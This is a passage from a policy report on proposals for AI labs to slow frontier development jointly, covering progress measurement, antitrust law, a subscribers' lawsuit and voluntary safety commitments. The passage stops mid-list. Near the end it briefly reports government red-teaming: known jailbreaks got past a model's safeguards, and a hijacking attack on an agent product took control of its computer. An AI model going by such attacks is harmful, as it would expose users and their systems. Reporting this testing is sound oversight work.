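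Releases also lag behind development. Labs had probably started on many of that autumn's models before Amodei wrote his essay, so a slowdown that began in September might not show in release dates until the following year.

The most serious problem is that a lab can advance without releasing anything. Hammond's regression on release dates, which Mowshowitz quoted, predicted a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. Hammond questioned whether that made sense and suspected that labs would by then keep new models private by default. If a lab's best model mainly helps build the next one, delaying its release would prevent some misuse but would not slow the process that worries Amodei most. The delay could also widen the gap between what the lab has and what outsiders know about.

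A better measure would track the ability of a lab's best model, whether or not the lab had released it. Outside evaluators could give that model the same secret tests every month. They could also record how much computing power the lab was using for training and how much of its research was done by AI systems. Suppose one lab releases nothing for three months while its best internal model rises from 100 to 115 points, and another lab releases four models in that time but its best one rises from 100 to 104. Counting releases would suggest that the first lab had stopped, when it was actually improving almost four times as fast as the second.

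The evaluators could keep the scores from rivals and report only whether the lab had stayed within an agreed limit. A harder problem is that tests stop working as models improve, and a limit can't be enforced if nobody can measure whether a lab has exceeded it. Hammond noted that METR could not measure how well models work by themselves on tasks longer than about 13 hours.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested rules that rely less on measuring speed. One would require labs to devote a minimum share of their computing power to alignment and safety. Another would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before a lab could continue. Mowshowitz prefers safety cases, though he thinks they are harder to implement. Under such a rule, a lab would have to wait until it had good evidence, but could then move quickly. But whoever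 judged the evidence would know far less about the model than the lab did.

No lab publishes regular scores for its best unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell whether any lab has slowed down since September. The public record does show that the labs have not agreed on a limit.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Opponents of pacing often argue that it would help whoever stays out, above all China. The strength of this argument depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose American labs would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months and Chinese labs in 18. If the American labs took the extra year that Amodei hopes for, they would reach it in 24 months, six months after the Chinese labs. To stay ahead, the United States would need export controls that delay China by more than six months, or China would have to slow down too.

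This explains why Amodei combines pacing with export controls. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three export control bills and believes America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers where they distil American models, which helps his case. Even so, America's lead may be much shorter than the extra year or two sought, and the second year would almost certainly require China's agreement.

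Hammond would deal with China only after the American labs have solved the problem among themselves. That order is practical, since Washington can't offer China a limit that American companies would ignore. American companies that stay outside the agreement are also a problem. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously missing from the employees' statement in July.

Another complaint is that a slowdown would protect whichever lab is ahead. Anthropic had already said in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, considered this convenient for Anthropic, because its rivals would stop developing while it kept earning billions of dollars in revenue.

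The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a test of sincerity in which the lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard, who does not want a slowdown himself, argued that by definition the frontier would then stop advancing. It would probably still advance, with different labs taking the lead in turn. A second lab could use the leader's model to overtake it, and would then have to stop using its own best model for frontier research while the others caught up. Labs would also have a reason to hide how good their models were. But the proposal would prevent any lab from turning a small lead into a permanent one, which is what critics of Anthropic fear.

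Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on what kind of limit the labs accept. Suppose Lab A's best model scores 100 on a common measure and Lab B's scores 90. If each lab may improve by no more than 5 points a quarter, Lab A can keep its 10-point lead while the rule lasts. If neither lab may go above 105 until it meets a safety standard, Lab A has to stop after gaining 5 points, and Lab B can catch up.

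Amodei has called for limits on the rate of progress, which would suit a lab that is ahead. OpenAI's proposal for common safety thresholds, published on the same day as his second essay, is closer to a ceiling and would suit a lab that is slightly behind. Both kinds of limit could make AI safer, so neither preference proves bad faith. But the difference suggests that the labs could agree on pacing in principle and still argue for a long time about which kind of limit to use.

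### Who should decide

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, believes that Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He thinks each part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. His main objection is that an industry should not design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He also argues that placing evaluators inside a lab will not work unless a government enforces it.

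Amodei answers part of this in his second essay. He asks for a law that lets states pass stricter ones and keeps companies liable for their mistakes. This would leave Anthropic with less control than a private agreement would. Some employees of rival labs also want elected governments to decide. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the July signers, wrote that democratic processes should set the pace of progress, not individual labs. He wanted to begin with laws that reveal how fast frontier training is going, because voters and lawmakers need that information to choose a pace.

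Until there is such a law, the companies will keep deciding the pace, since each chooses how much to spend on training and when to move on to the next model. Karpf's argument is a good reason to distrust a private agreement as a permanent solution, but a weaker reason to object to a lab slowing down before the law requires it.

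## Antitrust law

A lab that slows down on its own runs almost no risk under American antitrust law. But if two labs agree to slow down, the government can sue them, and so can their customers, who may claim three times their losses. In the clearest cases, prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove both that the companies agreed and that their agreement was unreasonable.

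### What counts as an agreement

Companies can make an illegal agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied. There was no direct evidence that they had discussed the request with one another, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the others had received it and that the plan would work only if all of them took part.

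Similar behaviour by itself isn't enough to establish an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers alleged that regional companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court ruled against the customers because each company had its own reasons not to enter the others' territory, and the customers had alleged no facts that pointed to an agreement. A lab that copies a rival's safeguard because it looks sensible is in the same position as those companies.

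Labs can't avoid the rule by acting through a separate organisation. American football's 32 teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company, and in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010) the Court treated the company's licensing decisions as agreements between the teams. If the labs control SAFA, their planned standards body, a court could likewise treat its rules as agreements between the labs.

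### How courts judge an agreement

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that a court will not consider the reasons for them. Competitors who fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers lose once the plaintiff proves that they did so.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can respond by showing that the agreement also benefits competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved the benefit in a less restrictive way. Such cases are slow and expensive, but defendants win most of them.

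A pact to slow AI development does not fit neatly into either category. Subscribers would compare it to a cartel that limits output. The labs would reply that courts use the per se rule only for kinds of agreements they know well, and that judges have little experience with pacts like this one.

### The engineers' safety defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court will not accept every good reason for an agreement. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethics rule that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work on bridges and buildings, which might endanger the public.

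The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition as the general policy, so a defendant can't win by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal" of the Sherman Act, and that anyone who wanted one had to ask Congress.

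This is a serious problem for joint pacing, because the argument that racing makes labs careless and so endangers everyone is almost the same as the engineers' argument about competition. A court could accept that argument as true and still rule against the labs.

The decision does leave some room for cooperation on safety. The Court accepted that professional rules can help competition, and labs could argue that a common safety test does this by letting customers compare models. But they would have to defend the test by its effect on the market rather than by the number of lives it might save.

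### Existing protections

Congress has made several exceptions for useful cooperation. A 1984 law requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason, and Congress later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. If the partners notify the government in time, they are liable only for a plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times as much. The law generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the partners' separate research.

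A standards body qualifies only if its procedures are open, balance the interests involved, and allow appeals. Even then, the protection from triple damages mainly covers the organisation and doesn't extend to competitors that stand to benefit from a standard. If SAFA's founders wrote its rules alone, they would probably get little protection from this law.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. In 2000, for example, the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to let energy companies exchange information about cyber threats. A letter does not bind courts or customers, and the department can still challenge the plan later.

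Companies have firmer protection for cyber threats, because a 2015 law lets them share threat information without antitrust liability. Its long-term renewal was still held up in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law is better suited to sharing information about a flaw that lets hackers into a lab's computers than about a jailbreak that gets a model to produce biological advice.

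The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after Supreme Court cases of 1961 and 1965, protects competitors who jointly petition the government, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore lobby together for a legal cap on training. The doctrine would not protect a private agreement between them to adopt the cap, even if they had also asked Congress for it.

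FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body that the labs took as their model, is further protected from antitrust law by federal supervision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed stockbrokers to fix their commissions because the SEC supervised the rates. When the White House dropped the idea of federal oversight for SAFA, the labs lost their best chance of making a similar argument.

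### Missing guidance

American companies currently have no official guidelines on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026 and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions in the meantime, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*.

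The old guidelines contained "safety zones", in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent efforts could compete with it. Neither protected agreements that were illegal per se, and the three leading AI labs together might not have met either condition.

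Several of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wanted the agencies to restore such zones. CEI, a free-market research group, asked for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. The agencies were still rewriting the guidelines in July.

### Five cases, from safest to riskiest

Suppose a lab finds a jailbreak and sends a vulnerability report to two rivals. This would be lawful in almost any form, because each lab can use the report to improve its own product and customers lose nothing. The antitrust risk comes from other information the engineers might include. If one adds that the flaw will delay the company's next model until March, its rivals learn that they don't need to hurry their own releases.

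*A joint research paper* is nearly as safe. Anyone can read it, including competitors who had no part in it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues on economic grounds for joint research at this early stage, because each company alone invests too little in discoveries that also benefit others. But if the organisations whose researchers wrote the 2025 paper on monitorability had promised each other never to use a cheaper design with unreadable reasoning, that promise would have needed a separate defence.

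The antitrust risk of *a common test standard* depends largely on who writes it and what happens to a company that fails. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of its model code, and won by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

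Labs could create a similar problem by writing a test that no open model can pass and persuading cloud companies to reject models without a certificate. They would face much less antitrust risk if outsiders could vote on the test, if the labs published evidence for each requirement, and if every company remained free to sell a model that failed.

*An agreed delay before release* is easier to defend if the labs still compete to release first. Suppose each lab promises to give an outside tester 30 days with every new model. The lab that finishes first still releases first. The labs can argue that customers get a better-tested product, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If the labs instead agree that nobody will release a new model before 1 June, they no longer compete to release first, and the agreement looks much more like a cartel, even if the delay is also 30 days.

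*An agreed cap on training* is the riskiest because it restricts research itself. In the nearest American precedent, the Justice Department accused the big carmakers in 1969 of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that would have reduced pollution. They settled without admitting guilt and promised to stop any such conduct. Labs that capped training would have a much better motive, but they would be arguing that safety justifies limiting competition, which the Supreme Court rejected as a defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

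Monitoring an agreement between labs increases its antitrust risk. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need inspections and penalties before they can trust each other to follow a cap, but a plaintiff could use both as evidence that the labs had made an agreement and were enforcing it. A vague promise is easier to defend in court but much less likely to slow any lab down.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in northern California. They alleged that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this had made paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The four want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and are asking for triple damages and an order to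 stop the alleged agreement.

The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on press reports and the executives' public statements, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later Lehane disclosed that the labs had been working together for weeks.

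*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination to the employees' July statement. The statement is weaker evidence because the employees were petitioning the government. A judge may still admit a petition as evidence of what the companies intended, but the companies can't be liable for the petition itself.

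The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they do not need to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The main weakness is that public support for an idea may not be an agreement to carry it out. None of the leaders who endorsed Amodei's essay named a limit, a date or a model to hold back. Google's four releases in seven weeks that autumn also make it harder to argue that Google had promised to slow down.

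The plaintiffs can answer with *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors accepted a plan without any known discussion among themselves. But the cinema manager in that case made specific demands, and the distributors changed their contracts to meet them. The labs' private talks could matter more than their public posts. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages to find out whether the labs discussed pace or only safety standards.

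The subscribers would also have to prove a loss, which would be hard because they would need to show how good the models would have been without the slowdown. If 10 million people pay $20 a month and a six-month slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less, they would lose $60 million in total, or $180 million once damages are tripled. The companies could afford that. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claim by early December 2026.

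### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. Officials would not have to join the conversations. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law before starting work.

Both can be right, because they may refer to different work. Labs can develop common tests under existing law if they are careful, but they would need much stronger protection to carry out the middle step of Amodei's pacing plan, in which companies jointly limit their rate of progress.

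A presidential waiver wouldn't fully protect the labs from antitrust claims, because subscribers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the government would have to supervise the agreement, and Trump has rejected the idea of pacing AI development altogether.

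The remaining route is legislation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In July, Schiff and Banks introduced an information-sharing bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Congress had enacted neither measure when the subscribers sued.

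The bill would also let companies coordinate their response to those risks if they notified the Justice Department in writing beforehand and proved that they qualified for protection. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would stay illegal, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), which lists Google among the bill's supporters. A related proposal from Representative Bob Latta, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covered coordination to reduce security risks through delay. Wording like that could matter a lot for pacing, depending on what companies were allowed to delay and for how long.

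Most of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another did not trust Congress to write a sensible exemption and preferred a business review letter, but had little confidence in today's agencies. A third warned that the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent officials from weighing safety against harm to competition.

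That last warning shows a gap in the majority's position. Guidance can explain which safety standards are lawful, but it can't legalise an agreement that the Supreme Court's reasoning forbids. If the labs need a joint cap on training, a new law would have to permit it.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggest how to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

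The two requests are compatible, since a company may want a law and also want permission to cooperate until Congress passes one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would protect far more than a few conversations, and it would take away customers' main legal remedy if the labs abused it.

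The charge of "moat-digging" is less convincing, because newcomers could catch up if the leading labs were the only ones to slow down. Congress could reduce the danger by refusing antitrust protection to agreements that bind newcomers or lock in the gaps between companies.

### European law

Companies that sell their models in Europe would still be subject to EU competition law even if the US granted an exemption. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It also covers looser coordination, so a single meeting at which rivals reveal their plans can be enough to violate it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

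In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to reduce pollution below the legal limit but agreed not to compete by doing so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The case is a clear warning about agreements to limit technology, although the carmakers were holding back a safety improvement, whereas the labs would be holding back technology they consider dangerous.

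Article 101 is more generous than American law in one respect. It allows agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. A common safety test could meet these conditions. A cap on training would be harder to justify, because the labs would have to show that slower development promotes progress.

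Companies have to judge for themselves whether their cooperation complies with EU competition law. Constantin pointed out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but its guidance letters do not bind courts.

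Hua and Belfield examined many of these questions in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), well before the labs talked publicly about a joint slowdown. They focused on EU law and found that several kinds of cooperation proposed by AI researchers could raise competition concerns. They also argued that companies could reduce the risk by designing their cooperation carefully. That advice works well for tests and research but less well for pacing agreements, whose purpose is to restrict competition.

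### How much the law gets in the way

Fear of a lawsuit can stop cooperation that a court would allow. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues that the worries of companies' own lawyers are holding back work on security. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, makes the general point that the damage is hard to see because companies narrow projects, delay them or never start them. It cites a March 2026 Lawfare analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may prevent labs from testing one another's unreleased models.

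Antitrust law may limit cooperation between labs, but they also have trade secrets to protect. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Labs have already shared jailbreaks and tested each other's public models without an exemption, which supports this view.

| Form of cooperation | How much antitrust law gets in the way | What else holds labs back |
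|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | Very little, if they leave out prices and plans | Revealing how advanced a model is |
| Testing one another's models | Little for public models, somewhat more for unreleased ones | Trade secrets |
| Common standards | Moderately, especially if the largest labs write them alone | Disagreement over tests and enforcement |
| Joint pacing | Severely, because the labs' best argument is one the Supreme Court has rejected | Distrust, verification and foreign rivals |
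| Joint approaches to government | Hardly at all in the US | Different commercial interests |

Labs can also use antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate. A lab that blames the law could send the Justice Department a detailed plan, ask for a business review letter and publish the request. The lab would lose much of its excuse if officials approved the plan, and Congress would know what kind of cooperation the law was preventing if they refused.

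## Joint promises to governments and how they were kept

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven rival companies had made the same eight promises about AI safety. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each accepted a White House request, so they did not have to negotiate the kind of private agreement that antitrust law makes risky. Governments have since arranged several more sets of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own.

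A government is a useful go-between for companies that distrust each other. When all the leading companies sign on the same day, each sees the others accept the same duties, and none has to go first. Labs in an assurance game need that reassurance. A chief executive can also tell investors that the company only agreed to what the president asked of everyone. Officials get promises in weeks, whereas a law might take years.

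The government's involvement reduces the antitrust risk without removing it. In *Interstate Circuit*, a cinema manager also sent every distributor the same request, and the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy. But officials are unlikely to prosecute companies for doing what they were asked to do, and most of these promises concern testing and disclosure, not the pace of development.

A signature alone is weak evidence of what a company will do. The company may have signed because it was already doing what the promise describes, or because the wording was loose enough to fit whatever it might do later.

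### The White House commitments of 2023

The seven companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, and to protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The companies also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

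Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed that September, according to a White House fact sheet on Longterm Wiki. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

The promises had no dates, and the White House did not appoint anyone to check them. The companies were supposed to keep them until laws covered much the same issues. Biden made some reporting compulsory by executive order in October 2023, but Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Officials then had little reason to ask about promises made to the previous president. In March 2025 Anthropic removed its list of the promises from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed, and Anthropic then said it was still committed to them and would add a section showing its progress.

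One promise was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. They had presumably been planning it already, so the White House may have influenced when they formed it more than whether they did.

The most detailed check on the other promises came two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani wrote a scoring guide for each of the eight promises and applied it to what all 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

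Wang and her co-authors could only score what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still guard its weights. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it to thieves, but one with poor security would also stay silent, so the public cannot tell them apart. The researchers recommended that companies disclose how they keep each promise in a form that others can verify. For security, an outside auditor could inspect the defences and publish only a verdict.

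An overall score can also hide a serious gap. If the eight promises were weighted equally, a company that scored zero on security and full marks on everything else would get 87.5%. The scores also don't measure what the promises changed. OpenAI hired outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the company promised the White House to do that kind of testing.

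### Seoul and its deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises to the British and South Korean governments, and four others joined later. The signers included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. This is one of the few safety pledges that both American and Chinese developers have signed.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits the companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments. Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies had to publish safety frameworks explaining all this by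 the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before they signed, so this part of the pledge required little of them. The other companies had more to do, and several waited until the last moment. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. xAI produced a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

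In March 2025 METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signers. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those missing. The cluster of documents in early February suggests that the deadline led companies to publish sooner, though many of those that met it would probably have published something eventually.

The promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks has been less stable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with this promise. But the Seoul text lets each company set its own limits, so Anthropic can revise them and argue that it still complies.

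### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Seoul signers also promised, with no deadline, to be open about how they carried out their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. The company published a six-page description of the model's safety about three weeks later and a more detailed one near the end of April.

In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. They argued that calling a publicly available model experimental did not excuse Google. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that those who checked Gemini 2.5 included outside testers.

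The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the pledge's purpose. Safety information is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model, and a label does not make a publicly available model less dangerous. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing this information after release, so it is harder to show that Google broke the pledge as written.

Other signers took advantage of the same gap. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published the model's safety report in August. Google, OpenAI and xAI had all published frameworks, at least in draft, by the deadline. They then disagreed with critics about when a duty that had no deadline applied. Because the same companies made both commitments in the same pledge, this comparison is better evidence for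 the value of deadlines than a comparison between unrelated pledges.

A California law in force since January 2026 sets the deadline that was missing. Large developers must publish a safety report no later than the day they deploy a new frontier model, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, and a company can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how it will meet them. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and persuade regulators that its own methods are good enough.

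Independent experts wrote the code. Its safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), sets out the rules for the most capable models. A signer has to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. It then sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally before putting it on the market.

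The code sets unusually exact deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company must report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It has five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten to report a death. These deadlines apply even if engineers are still working out what happened, but the company can send further details later.

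Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it and complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

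Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the signers have kept to the code, because signers send their reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Scorecards that count public documents will therefore miss much of what the code achieves. An official who reads a full report in private may learn more than the public does from a published summary, provided the AI Office has enough skilled staff to scrutinize the report.

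### Agreements to let governments test models

At the British summit of November 2023, leading labs agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release, but they were slow to do so. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major lab to have given the British institute anything close to such access. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. For example, a lab may still be changing its model a few days before launch, so an institute that tests too early examines a different version from the one released.

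Written agreements helped the labs keep their promises. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their launches. They published the results, including the finding that known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

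The institutes also found problems that the labs had missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker could combine the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent to take control of the computer it was using, and this attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

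In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI assess early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Google joined almost two years after its main rivals, although it had started working with the British institute before they did.

Labs face no penalty for breaking these agreements, and the institutes cannot block a release. The labs have kept using the agreements anyway, probably because they benefit from the institutes' access to secret intelligence. Both sides want the tests to happen, whereas they did not both want safety reports published promptly.

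### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models early. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that he signed it in private, less than two weeks after rejecting a much broader draft.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) would first develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The NSA's director would then decide whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the tests concern cyber abilities, a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a biological virus would not qualify.

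The developer of a covered model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the two would choose together. These partners would use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, much as Anthropic's partners do in Project Glasswing. The 30 days end at this early release, so if the government received a model on 1 March, the partners on 31 March and the public in May, officials would have had it for about two months before the public launch. As in Hassabis's plan, though, 30 days is only a maximum.

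The order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approval for new models. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that Trump had created the structure for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory. Ropes & Gray expected participation to become harder to refuse over time, because companies that stayed out might face informal pressure or damage to their reputations once their rivals had joined.

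Formal pressure came much sooner, with an export-control order against Anthropic only ten days after Trump signed. Adam Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority had apparently become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". OpenAI's agreement to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 is poor evidence that voluntary promises work, because the company had just seen the government act against a competitor.

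Agencies had until 1 August to design the detailed terms for companies, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The White House did not publish the terms, and on 9 September a coalition asked Trump to do so (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A month later the terms were still secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not be sure which models they covered or whether participating companies could still share their models with foreign governments.

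Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the test would show hackers which abilities the NSA considers most useful. But companies' duties and the limits on officials could be public without revealing the test. Until they are, outsiders cannot check whether a company has done what it agreed to do or whether the government treats competitors equally.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 began with Meta. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson the week before, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft. The two executives' opposition had reportedly helped stop a federal standards body, and the accord they helped arrange has no regulator.

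Zuckerberg and Huang signed the agreement with Trump, as did Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

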